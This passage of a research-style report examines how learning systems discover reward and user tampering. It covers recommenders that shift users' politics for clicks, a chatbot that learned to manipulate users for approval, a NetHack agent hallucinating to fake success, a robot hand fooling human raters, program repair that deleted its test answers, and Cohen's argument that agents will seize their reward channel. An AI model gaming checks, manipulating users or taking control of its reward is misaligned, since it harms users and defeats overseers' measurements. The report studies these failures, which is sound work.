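After training, the agent's recommendations to left-wing users had three phases. For roughly the first quarter of an episode, it recommended mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it switched to mostly right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it recommended mostly left-wing articles, which the user was now more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and gave centrists what they had preferred from the start. The same phases appeared when Kasirzadeh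 and Evans retrained the agent and when they tested it on new users.

A recommender can get more clicks by first showing a user articles from the opposing side. Suppose that each opposing article multiplies the user's probability of clicking on an article from their own side by exactly 1.1, up to 0.75. A recommender that shows the strong left-wing user only left-wing articles gets 12 clicks on average. If it starts with seven right-wing articles, it gets fewer than one click from them on average, but they raise the click probability for left-wing articles from 0.4 to the cap. The average total is then about 18 clicks.

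The measured advantage was smaller than this example suggests. A crude baseline, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stayed with the source that had done best, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the agent kept settling on the harmful policy even though a safer one earned about as much reward. However, about a third of the baseline's random recommendations to a partisan user come from the opposing side, so the baseline polarises users too.

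Kasirzadeh and Evans formally define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if at least one of its recommendations differs from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations did not change users' preferences. The experiment has no agent trained in such a world. The centrist users are the closest to a control, and the agent's different treatment of them is fairly good evidence that it had learned to use its effect on preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning with a table of values for its convergence guarantee, but the guarantee does not strictly apply here because the agent cannot observe the user's preferences.

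### A common action with a late reward

An untrained recommender that picks sources at random shows a partisan user about ten opposing articles in its first episode. Even after it has settled on the user's favourite source, epsilon-greedy exploration with $\epsilon = 0.1$ would produce about one opposing article per episode. Distance kept REALab's agents from their blocks, but nothing similar keeps the recommender from showing these articles, so their rarity is a weak barrier to discovering tampering by trial and error.

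The delay in reward is an obstacle to this kind of tampering. In the worked example, showing the strong left-wing user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one immediately loses 0.3 expected clicks. It raises the probability of a click on each later left-wing article by 0.04, so the recommender needs eight more recommendations to recover the loss. A myopic agent would never show the right-wing article. Showing one opposing article at the start of the episode is still not worthwhile with a discount factor of 0.85, but it is with 0.9.

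The delayed gain is also hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in clicks. One opposing article at the start adds about 0.86 clicks to the episode's expected total, while chance moves the total up or down by about 2.7. An agent that compared whole episodes would need about 80 with the article and 80 without it to detect the difference with reasonable confidence. That is few for a simulation, and a busy website could collect as many sessions quickly.

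In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used PPO to train myopic and long-horizon recommenders on the same simulated users. They represented a user's preferences as a direction on a circle, initially near 130°. Users chose more predictably as their preferences approached 80° or 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences toward those angles. Exploration was easy because PPO chose among only six kinds of recommendation list.

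The long-horizon recommender moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. Its total engagement was 7.49, compared with 5.71 for the myopic recommender. But when the researchers rescored the same choices by the preferences users had at the start, the long-horizon recommender scored −0.08 and the myopic one scored 1.99. The myopic recommender also moved preferences in the same direction, though much less.

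Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, work through a case in which the length of the interaction determines whether influencing a user yields a positive total reward. A system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. The first exposure is worth −100 to him but turns him into a believer, and each later exposure is then worth 100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so it is positive from the third step on. If the interaction never ended, the discounted total would be positive for any discount factor above 0.5.

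In their clickbait example, by contrast, a myopic system chooses clickbait and a system with a longer horizon avoids it, because clickbait earns more engagement immediately but makes users lose trust in the recommendations. A short horizon doesn't prevent influence that needs only one step, just as MONA doesn't prevent single-step exploits.

Delay is also a practical problem for companies that want to optimise for the long term. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) reports that the industry often trains recommenders to predict whether a user will briefly engage with an item. The audio service Spotify has to wait 60 days to measure directly whether listeners stick with a newly released podcast. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) replaces retention with substitute rewards that arrive earlier and in far greater numbers, aiming to serve users'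 long-term interests better than clicks do. But if a shift in users' tastes raises an early substitute reward, a learner could also discover sooner that the shift increases its reward.

### Testing whether a myopic learner stays myopic

Setting the discount factor to zero should remove any reason to invest in changing users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. Their tests were small enough that a learner would almost certainly act on any incentive that was not hidden.

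In the main test, an agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The cooperative move resembles an opposing article, because it gives up reward now to improve the agent's next situation. A myopic learner should defect, and Krueger and colleagues count it as a failure if the agent mostly cooperates.

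REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero passed the test. Q-learning with the same discount factor failed in 10 of 30 runs, but only from a contrived starting point, in which the agent began after a cooperative move with an artificial memory of a defection that had gone badly. From other starting points, it always learned to defect.

The failures come from a correlation between successive moves. An epsilon-greedy agent that currently prefers cooperation has usually just cooperated, so its average reward for cooperating comes mostly from the favourable row of the table. If it switches to defection, it earns 0.5 once and −0.5 after that, which soon brings its average reward for defecting back down. In the failed runs, both estimates stayed around −0.07 and the agent cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. The correction for rare queries in decoupled Q-learning addresses a similar distortion.

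A second test uses supervised learning to train a program to predict two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other will be exactly zero on the next step. Predicting that high makes the current prediction slightly less accurate but the next one easier. Ordinary training passed this test as well.

### Selection among learners as a second level of trial and error

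Population-based training changes the outcome. It trains several learners side by side and, after a set number of steps, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. It also randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner in the experiment still updated itself only on immediate results, and the outer loop compared learners only by their performance on the last step before each selection. Even so, large populations with frequent selection often failed both tests.

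This outer loop is another form of trial and error, in which each trial is a whole learner and copying takes the place of reinforcement. It can spread cooperation only if a cooperative learner appears. Krueger and colleagues drew each learner's starting tendency at random from a distribution in which about 1.4% of learners would begin by cooperating at least 90% of the time. The chance of having at least one such learner is 13% in a population of 10 and 76% in a population of 100, and a population of 1,000 is practically certain to have one. This fits their finding that larger populations failed more often.

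A population of 1,000 also needs 1,000 times as much experience as one learner over the same number of steps. Between selections, each learner's updates push it back towards defection, so the outer loop has to act often to preserve a cooperative learner. Shorter intervals between selections did produce more failures.

Cooperation survived even when the outer loop selected learners after every step and so could not add up rewards over time. In an example adapted from Krueger and colleagues, five learners cooperate until one switches to defection. The defector earns 0.5, so the outer loop replaces another learner with a copy of it. On the next step the copy earns 0.5, but the original has defected twice in a row and earns −0.5. A step later both defectors earn −0.5 while the others earn 0. The outer loop then starts to replace the defectors, and by the sixth step all five learners cooperate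 again.

Starting cooperation is harder than preserving it. Among defectors, a learner that cooperates once earns −1, the worst score in the population. It has to cooperate on two steps in a row before its score benefits, so delay is an obstacle at this level too.

Krueger and colleagues also tried REINFORCE as the outer loop, using it to maximise total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. An outer loop can therefore bring out the incentive either by maximising reward over more than one step or by selecting learners whose present behaviour correlates with a good past.

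Moving the learners between copies of the environment at every step largely prevented the failures, because when one learner gave up reward, the benefit went to whichever learner came next. But with 10 learners and selection after every step, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

The researchers then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict what each user would click. Showing an article always increased that user type's interest in the topic, so every recommender changed its users to some extent. User types that liked what they saw also visited more often. Over 20 trials, the researchers compared 20 networks trained separately with 20 that underwent selection for accuracy every ten steps.

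With selection, accuracy rose faster and the mix of users changed faster. Users' interests also changed faster, and by more overall. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the site. The mix of users can change without anyone's tastes changing, since a recommender can also raise its accuracy by driving away the people it predicts badly.

Better predictions could have caused some of the extra change, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Selection was associated with more change above 60% accuracy and less change below it. This comparison is hard to interpret, though, because a site with one type of user is easier to predict. Moving the networks between copies of the site did not help. The researchers suggest that the copies had diverged, so good behaviour in one was no longer good in another.

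### Users built to be shiftable

All three groups built an effect into their simulated users that a recommender could exploit. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model of polarisation greatly simplified, and Carroll and colleagues (2022) say that they chose their set-up so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, added gradual changes of belief and users who leave, but gave some agents rewards designed to encourage manipulation, so results from those agents can't show whether a reward for clicks alone would lead to manipulation. Like the gridworlds, these experiments provide little evidence of how often such an opportunity arises, in this case with real users.

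Language models can simulate users with more complicated reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on approval from simulated users. The chatbot started from a model with safety training and explored only through random variation in its replies, yet it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks.

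In that setting the benefit of influencing a user came within a two-turn conversation, so there was little delay to overcome. Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic. In a therapy setting, they made only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement, and these users gave their approval immediately. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background and behaved properly with the rest.

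Other simulations suggest slower effects. In *SimUSER* (2025), a language model played 50 users who were recommended only action and horror films. They came to rate those genres more highly, mainly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. A learner would need a long horizon to benefit from such a slow change. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who respond by consuming fewer recommendations, which lets their opinions move back towards where they began. With such users, a learner could lose the later clicks that make an early sacrifice of reward worthwhile.

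Two studies use language models to examine how recommendations affect people, which is a separate question from whether a learner comes to exploit the effect. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives its simulated users personas, memory and the ability to reflect, and measures how varied their recommendations remain. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) leaves out memory and repeated exposure, and much of a delayed effect would have to work through these. It also describes the resemblance between such simulations and human behaviour as an open question.

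Evidence from real platforms is mixed. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) calls experimental findings on the diversity of what people consume "often conflicting". Some studies find that recommenders lead individuals to explore more but concentrate overall demand on fewer items, and others find that recommenders narrow individual choices. Neither result would show that a recommender had learned to change its users to get more clicks later.

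### Whether changed tastes count as tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that their agent does not engage in reward tampering. A click earns a reward of 1 both before and after the user becomes more partisan, so the reward function is unchanged. The probability of a click does change, but it is part of the environment's transitions, so they call the behaviour "transition tampering". It can still count as reward tampering if the reward process is taken to include the people who supply the reward, and if clicks no longer track what the designers wanted. It would not count if the designers wanted only clicks, because the agent would then have done its task well.

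A change in behaviour also may not reflect a change in taste. The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) disputes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's claim that the way to maximise clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable". The forum version points out that someone who discovers a new video channel may predictably watch more of it without any change in what they want. This objection is weaker for the simulated news readers, because their click probabilities rise without their learning about anything new.

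Even a real change of taste may be welcome. Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that telling a different story about the same mathematical example can make the influence on Bob seem desirable, so the formal description does not determine whose preferences should count. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preference change as natural and objects mainly to large or rapid changes that a system drives. It proposes limits on how far a system may move someone's preferences from a baseline, both at each step and in total. No choice of baseline is neutral. In Carroll and colleagues' (2022) simulation, even random recommendations moved users' preferences, towards the region opposite the one where the trained recommenders sent them.

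## Three cases nobody planned: a NetHack player, a robot hand and a program repairer

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers built the opportunity to tamper into the simulation, so a sceptic could say that the learners only found what had been left for them. In the next three cases, the researchers were studying exploration in a difficult game, learning from human judgement, and automatic bug fixing, not tampering. Each time, trial and error led to an exploit that nobody had meant to provide.

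### Eating a hallucinogen to see the Oracle

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game that generates new levels each time someone plays. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) describes software that lets reinforcement learners play it. One of its tasks is to find the Oracle, a character who lives somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels. The agent's only reward comes when it reaches the Oracle, and monsters usually kill an unskilled player long before the fifth level.

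Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, gave the agent a second reward to help it explore. NetHack shows a short message on 10 to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." The researchers asked Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to compare 500,000 pairs of screens by their messages and choose the one that suggested better play. They then trained a small network to give each message $m$ a score $r_\phi(m)$ that fitted these choices. Messages in the lower half of the scores earn nothing, and the rest earn

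$$r_{\text{message}} = \frac{r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^3}$$

where $N(m)$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. The second appearance of a message is therefore worth an eighth of the first, and the third is worth a twenty-seventh.

PPO trained the agent on a weighted sum of the two rewards. With the published weights, reaching the Oracle counted for 5,000 times as much as a new message that scored one standard deviation above average. The language model contained a lot of information about NetHack, but this reached the agent only through the message scores. The agent had no model of how the software checks for the Oracle.

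The agent succeeded in about 30% of games, on a task where no earlier method had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. But when Klissarov and colleagues looked at how it played, they saw that it almost never left the first level. It had learned the following routine:

1. It survives on the first level, for thousands of turns if necessary, until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
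2. It kills the mold.
3. It eats the corpse and begins to hallucinate, which makes monsters look like other creatures chosen at random.
4. It finds another monster and does not attack it, even if the monster attacks first.
5. If it survives for long enough while still hallucinating, the monster eventually looks like the Oracle.

The software declares the task complete when a character near the agent looks like the Oracle. Hallucination changes the input to this check, not the check itself, so this is input tampering, like the bucket in the tomato world. The bucket gave a reward as soon as the agent stepped into it, but the NetHack agent had to complete several steps first, including not attacking when it normally would.

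*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, gives the success rate as 40%. The original figure of about 30% is an average over ten runs, so it does not show how many of them discovered the trick. Since the agent hardly ever left the first level, nearly all its successes must have been hallucinated.

### How the agent got as far as the mold

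An agent trained on the task reward alone did not discover the trick. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) later trained such an agent five times, for two billion steps each, and it failed the Oracle task completely. The reward was too sparse for the agent to find either the intended solution or the trick. Klissarov and colleagues also tried three kinds of novelty bonus and a version of their own method that valued every message equally, but none of these made meaningful progress.

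The language model's preferences probably helped because they rewarded the first steps of the routine directly. The highest-scoring messages include "You kill the newt!" and the game's questions about whether to eat the corpse of a sewer rat or a rothe, another monster. The reward for a message falls quickly as it repeats, so an agent that has already killed and eaten several rats gets more reward from a creature it has not yet killed in that game, such as a yellow mold. Agents trained only on the message reward also killed more monsters and lived longer than agents trained on the game's score, so they had more time to meet a rare one. The researchers had also changed the software to let the agent eat items it carried, which may have made eating easier to learn.

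Once an agent hallucinates regularly, it can see the Oracle by chance. If a monster takes on one of 400 appearances at random every turn, an agent that stays beside it has a 22% chance of seeing the Oracle within 100 turns and a 53% chance within 300. The first success brings a reward thousands of times larger than the reward for a good message, so PPO has a strong signal to learn from.

Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers had a similar explanation. They suspected that better exploration had exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", because each reward leads to acceptable behaviour on its own, but combining them led to an exploit. The agent learned to survive, kill and eat from the message reward, and the Oracle reward then reinforced a use of these skills that nobody had foreseen.

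The discovery also depended on details that seem unimportant. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the language model's instructions without changing their meaning much, the agent learned to descend through the dungeon and find the real Oracle. A developer who had used only the second wording might have concluded that the task had no loophole.

The researchers then changed the check so that success did not count while the agent was hallucinating. With the original instructions, the agent could still solve this version, though less often, so it was able to learn the task without the exploit. Like Osei's cleaning robot, it seems to have settled on the exploit because it was easier to learn.

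### A hand between the camera and the object

Motif replaced human judges with a language model in a method that Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, had developed for people. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and chooses the one that comes closer to the goal. The software fits a reward function $\hat r$ to these choices and trains the agent on it, while the person goes on comparing new clips. *B-Pref* (2021) gives the formula that links the reward function to the choices. For clips $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, the predicted probability that the person prefers $\sigma^1$ is

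$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}$$

For example, if one clip's total reward is 1 higher than the other's, the formula predicts that the person will choose it 73% of the time.

In one task, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. The research team wrote in a 2017 OpenAI blog post that the hand instead moved between the camera and the object, so it only looked as though it was grasping it. They solved the problem by adding visual cues that helped people judge depth.

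Few other details are on record. The passage that Dharna and colleagues quote from the blog post describes the behaviour in one sentence and the remedy in another. It does not give the number of training runs or human comparisons, the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared, or how well the hand grasped before or after the change. Dharna and colleagues add that people saw the scene from only one viewpoint. Africa and Ting cite the 2017 research paper for the case, as if for an ordinary experimental result, but the description comes from the blog post.

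If people preferred clips in which the hand covered the object, the fitted reward function would give those positions a higher reward, and training would make them more frequent. This could happen without the agent knowing that there was a camera or a person. The blog post says that such agents adopt policies that "trick the evaluators", which could suggest that the agent understood what people would see, but the training method explains the behavior more simply.

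The hand altered the picture from which people judged its success. Since the camera and the people were part of the reward process, this fits the definition of input tampering. Africa and Ting nevertheless use the case as an example of reward hacking, which they distinguish from interference with the measurement. Their classification has some merit, because the hand didn't move or damage the camera, and any attempt to grasp the object would also have changed the picture.

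Nobody recorded how many steps the manoeuvre took, but it may have been a single continuous movement, and it was probably much easier to find than a real grasp. A hand that only has to look right from one viewpoint mainly needs to be in the right place in two dimensions, while a real grasp requires the right position in three and then closing the fingers properly. If the hand must come within 1 cm of the correct depth in a space 50 cm deep, removing that requirement makes the target about 25 times as large, without counting the difficulty of closing the fingers.

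Comparing clips also gives the agent feedback on partial success. A person who sees two clips without a real grasp will probably choose the one in which the hand looks closer to the object. Each such choice shifts the reward function slightly towards positions that look right. The agent can then learn the false grasp gradually, whereas the NetHack agent received its large reward only at the end of a long routine.

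People also tend to judge clips quickly. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or less than four seconds each. This estimate is not specific to the robot hand, but a person working at that speed would have little time to consider depth.

### Deleting the right answers

The third case, GenProg, does not use reinforcement learning. The tool repairs a faulty program by a process modelled on biological evolution. It makes many altered copies of it and runs each copy on a set of tests. The copies that pass the most tests become the parents of the next generation, which GenProg produces through small random edits (mutation) and by combining parts of two parents (crossover). According to *Evolutionary Program Repair*, the project's website, the search ends when it finds a candidate that fixes the fault and keeps the program's required functions.

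This is a very simple form of trial and error. Unlike a Q-learning agent, which keeps an estimate of what each action is worth, a candidate program in GenProg estimates nothing and never receives its own score. The mutation step makes edits without predicting their effects, and the selection step uses only the test results. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that evolution lacks foresight. A useful edit spreads because GenProg copies the programs that contain it, much as population-based training copies its best learners.

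Lehman and colleagues describe experiments that scored each candidate program by how closely its output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted all the files of correct output when it ran. The test function then had nothing to compare outputs against, so it gave perfect scores to that candidate and all the others in its generation.

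Weimer, one of GenProg's creators, had given a shorter account earlier in the lecture slides *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (2013). The slides describe a "fix" that deleted the file of trusted output and then produced no output. Weimer places this example in work on repairing programs in assembly and binary form, the low-level code that a processor runs.

The candidate changed the reference that the test function used to measure success, but not the function's code, so this too is input tampering. In Weimer's version, the candidate had to both delete the files and produce empty output. In Lehman and colleagues' version, deleting the files seems to have been enough, since it also gave perfect scores to candidates that had done nothing unusual. Neither account explains which edit caused a program to delete the files.

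Reinforcement learners often have to tamper several times before they learn to do it regularly, but here a single accident was enough. The files stayed deleted after the candidate had finished running, so other candidates scored just as well and selection did not favour the one responsible. A perfect score also normally ends the search. Shah worried about this kind of lasting damage with decoupled approval.

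Such an accident was likely because the candidates ran as ordinary programs with permission to delete files, they could access the correct answers, and the test function treated a missing file as a success. A repair tool also tries many candidates. If one candidate in 10,000 deletes the files, a search through 400 candidates has about a 4% chance of producing one that does, but 100 such searches have a 98% chance.

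Weimer's slides list other accidents from the same project. Some candidates killed the program that had started them, and others sent so much email that Amazon's cloud service issued a spam warning. Candidates that always crashed passed their tests because two pieces of testing software interpreted the error code differently. There were also ordinary cases of gaming. In one, GenProg "repaired" a security hole in a web server by removing the feature that contained it, which none of the five tests used. With a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

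Weimer recommends asking of every test whether it could be passed by a program that is empty, runs forever or always crashes. These checks are sensible because a random search will probably produce such programs early. They would not have revealed the problem with the deleted files, though, since an empty program leaves the correct answers in place.

### Finds without a count of the searches

The NetHack case is well documented and is enough on its own to refute the sceptic's objection that learners tamper only where an experimenter has set up the opportunity. The GenProg case adds support, although it rests on brief accounts by people close to the work. The robot hand is the weakest evidence of the three because so little about it is on record.

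In their retrospective *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) conclude that many of GenProg's design decisions mattered less than its role as an "existence proof" that software could repair real programs automatically. The deleted files similarly show that blind search can interfere with its own scoring, but not how often it does.

Collections of anecdotes are a poor guide to frequency because researchers have no story to submit when a training run goes as expected, and compilers may publish only some of the stories they receive. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution, received 90 submissions and published 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Dharna and colleagues present 26 cases, 16 newly told by the scientists involved and the rest drawn from public sources. They mostly leave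 out tests that researchers staged to provoke bad behaviour, which makes their collection useful for answering the sceptic's objection.

The two collections cannot show how common exploits are, because thirty stories could come from 60 projects of which half ran into an exploit, or from 30,000 projects of which one in a thousand did. Lehman and colleagues nevertheless write that the number and variety of their examples suggest that surprise is common in digital evolution, and Dharna and colleagues call unexpected behaviour "commonplace" in modern AI. They may well be right, since many of them have decades of experience. Surprise is also a much broader category than tampering. Lehman and colleagues' examples include evolved dance music and a table design that somebody built and used for nearly twenty years.

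Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their own experiments surprise them. The survey would help estimate how common such surprises are, which individual cases cannot show, though it would still depend on what people noticed and remembered.

Missing cases can also make tampering look rarer than it is, because researchers can report an exploit only if they notice it. If Klissarov and colleagues had published their success rate without watching the agent play, the Oracle result would have looked like a breakthrough in exploration. Lehman and colleagues add that researchers usually treat such behaviour as a nuisance, fix the fault and publish only the experiments that worked.

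People who compile these examples also choose stories that are fun to tell. A player that eats a hallucinogenic mold is more memorable than a misread error code, so accidental tampering may typically be simpler than the published examples suggest. Details can also change, as when the NetHack agent's success rate of about 30% became 40% in retelling.

A study can measure how often tampering happens if it includes the runs without tampering. Smith, Barr and colleagues did this for a related problem when they tested GenProg and a second repair tool on 998 bugs, looking for patches that passed the available tests but broke other functions users would want. A similar study of tampering could give every candidate program access to the files containing the correct answers, then count how many searches end with those files deleted and how many don't.

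Of the three cases, only the NetHack experiment gives some idea of what the discovery depended on, because Klissarov and colleagues also reported the versions in which the agent did not find the trick. With the task reward alone, or with a novelty bonus, the agent found neither the hallucination nor the Oracle. With reworded instructions, it found the Oracle without the trick. These comparisons cover only a few settings in one game.

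## Whether exploration can stand in for a model of the reward process

The NetHack agent learned to hallucinate without any representation of the check it exploited. The best-known argument that advanced agents will tamper with their reward describes a different route, in which an agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, tests them and acts on the result. Exploration can replace some of these steps, but not all.

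### A number on a box

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from its observations. If people send it a large reward to show that they are satisfied, it may conclude that the sending of the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

Cohen and Hutter explain the argument for general readers in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that says how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Everything the agent has seen fits both the hypothesis that reward equals the number on the box and the hypothesis that reward equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by putting a piece of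 paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, so from then on it will try to control what the camera sees.

An agent that plans can work out whether the test is worthwhile before touching any paper. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the test forfeits one step's reward, and, if the camera hypothesis is right, a paper with a 1 on it would raise the reward to 1 on each of the next $N$ steps. Testing increases expected reward if the agent gives that hypothesis a probability above $0.6/(0.4N)$. This threshold is 30% with five steps left and 0.15% with 1,000.

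Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview.

| Assumption | Does it require hypotheses about the source of reward? | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A very competent agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | Yes | Narrow tasks that need no such reasoning |
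| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | Yes, because it needs rival hypotheses to compare | An agent that Cohen designed to violate it |
| It does not find the box hypothesis far more plausible than the camera hypothesis | Yes | Chess, where "winning brings reward" is much the simpler explanation |
| Experiments are cheap | Only in that the agent needs something to test | Myopic agents, for which a test takes up much of the time that counts |
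| Some course of action would give the agent enough power to secure its reward | No | An agent sealed in a room with its operator, whose rewards stop when the operator leaves |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker opponents if winning is possible | No | No exception given |

Suppose a model-free learner is in front of the same camera, with a stack of numbered cards within reach. It has no hypotheses, so it meets none of the first three assumptions. But if it sometimes picks up a card at random, it will eventually hold a 1 in front of the lens, and the high reward will make it more likely to do so again. For this one channel, the learner can therefore discover tampering by accident, without running the experiment.

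*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) explains why an accident can be such good evidence. It argues that when an agent learns from its own exploration, nothing unobserved influences both its exploratory actions and its rewards, so what tends to follow an action is also what the action causes. A learner that studies other people's records can't assume this. Suppose a cleaning crew always drapes a cloth over an office camera before cleaning. From the records, a learner could see that reward was high after draping, but not whether the cloth or the cleaning was responsible. A robot that draped the cloth at random moments would soon learn what the cloth does. Even a learner's own experience can mislead it if its estimates leave out something that matters, as Q-learning's estimates sometimes did in the prisoner's dilemma test of Krueger and colleagues.

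The accident with the card raises the value of holding up a card in that situation, and a neural network may extend this to situations that look similar. But the accident does not establish the general point that reward depends on the camera. The learner also has no experience that matches the later part of the argument, in which the agent secures the camera against asteroids and meddling humans, because nothing has yet interfered with its card.

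Cohen told Hear This Idea that an agent that tampered without first taking over the world would be switched off, so small acts of tampering would be a poor way to get long-term reward. A learner that can't foresee being switched off has no reason to hold back, so its tampering should appear early, while it is still minor and easy to notice.

Cohen says little directly about model-free learners. He accepts that a policy could do certain narrow tasks well without working out what it is supposed to achieve. But he expects that a random mutation search for a policy that can handle a wide range of tasks would end with one that works this out as it acts. His example is an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do very well, it has to use the first few plays of each game to find out what scores points.

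If Cohen is right, an agent can acquire a model of its reward through trial and error over policies. The gridworld and REALab experiments can't settle this, because each agent faced the same task throughout training and never needed to work out a new goal. Cohen's prediction concerns agents trained on far more varied tasks.

### An incentive is not yet a discovery

Everitt and colleagues start from the objective and make no assumption about how the agent reasons. They define an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. In their diagrams, arrows represent causal influence. If no path leads from an action through some part of the world to the reward, the agent has no instrumental goal to influence that part. A path shows only that such a goal is possible, because the influence might be zero.

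Everitt and colleagues claim that standard reinforcement learners "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper. One exception is an agent whose reward function already gives every state the maximum reward. The claim is about what would raise reward, whether or not the agent has any way to find out. Everitt and colleagues argue that future learning systems could discover such exploits because people can plainly see how the exploits would increase reward. This argument relies on foresight, so it doesn't show that a learner without foresight could discover them.

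The rocks-and-diamonds grid shows how much the definition of tampering leaves out. At the start, the reward function wrongly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds, and a "user" tile corrects it. The agent tampers if it avoids the user tile or steps on either of the two tiles that reverse the sign of a reward.

In the illustrated layout, the agent starts directly above the user. It can set both signs to plus in four moves by stepping onto the user tile, which makes diamonds count positively, and then walking to the tile that reverses the sign for rocks. Three of the 256 possible sequences of four moves do this, so an agent moving at random has a 1.2% chance of doing it in its first four moves.

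But reversing the sign brings no reward if the goal area is empty, so the learner would notice the change only after it pushed something in. If a rock already lay in the goal area and counted as −1, reversing the sign would raise the reward by 2 on every step, which the learner would notice immediately. The incentive to tamper is present in both cases, but it is far easier to discover in the second.

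A learner can discover by chance how to avoid the user even more easily. If it happens to walk round the user and push a rock into the goal area, it earns reward, and each of its moves is an ordinary part of the task. It can therefore start learning a behaviour that Everitt and colleagues count as tampering without doing anything rare.

Africa and Ting give conditions under which controlling the reward channel is always better than working. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The manipulating action always gives an expected reward of 1, it is available in every state, and no task action gives an expected reward above some limit $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1. An agent that always manipulates earns $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most that anyone could. An agent that takes one task action and then behaves as well as possible earns at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so

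$$Q^*(s,a_{\text{manipulate}}) - Q^*(s,a_{\text{task}}) \ge 1 - r_{\text{task}} > 0$$

The proof is correct, but it is about $Q^*$, the true value of an action under the best policy, while a learner acts on its own estimates. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a reward of 0.8 for honest work, manipulating forever is worth 100, compared with 80 for working forever. A learner that has never tried manipulating may still estimate its value at 0 and so keep working.

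Much here depends on the condition that manipulation is available everywhere. The self-grading language models met this condition, but the tomato world and REALab did not. In the same example, an agent that earns nothing on its way to the reward channel would gain by going there only if the channel was at most 22 steps away.

Metoyer's button was available everywhere but failed a different condition, because repeated presses could not keep giving the maximum reward.

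Africa and Ting write that a language model can choose the highest grade if it "learns the causal link" from its action to its reward. REINFORCE, the method they used, does not require the model to represent that link. Their results are therefore consistent with simple reinforcement of something the models already did occasionally.

### Whether reward attracts an agent that has never tampered

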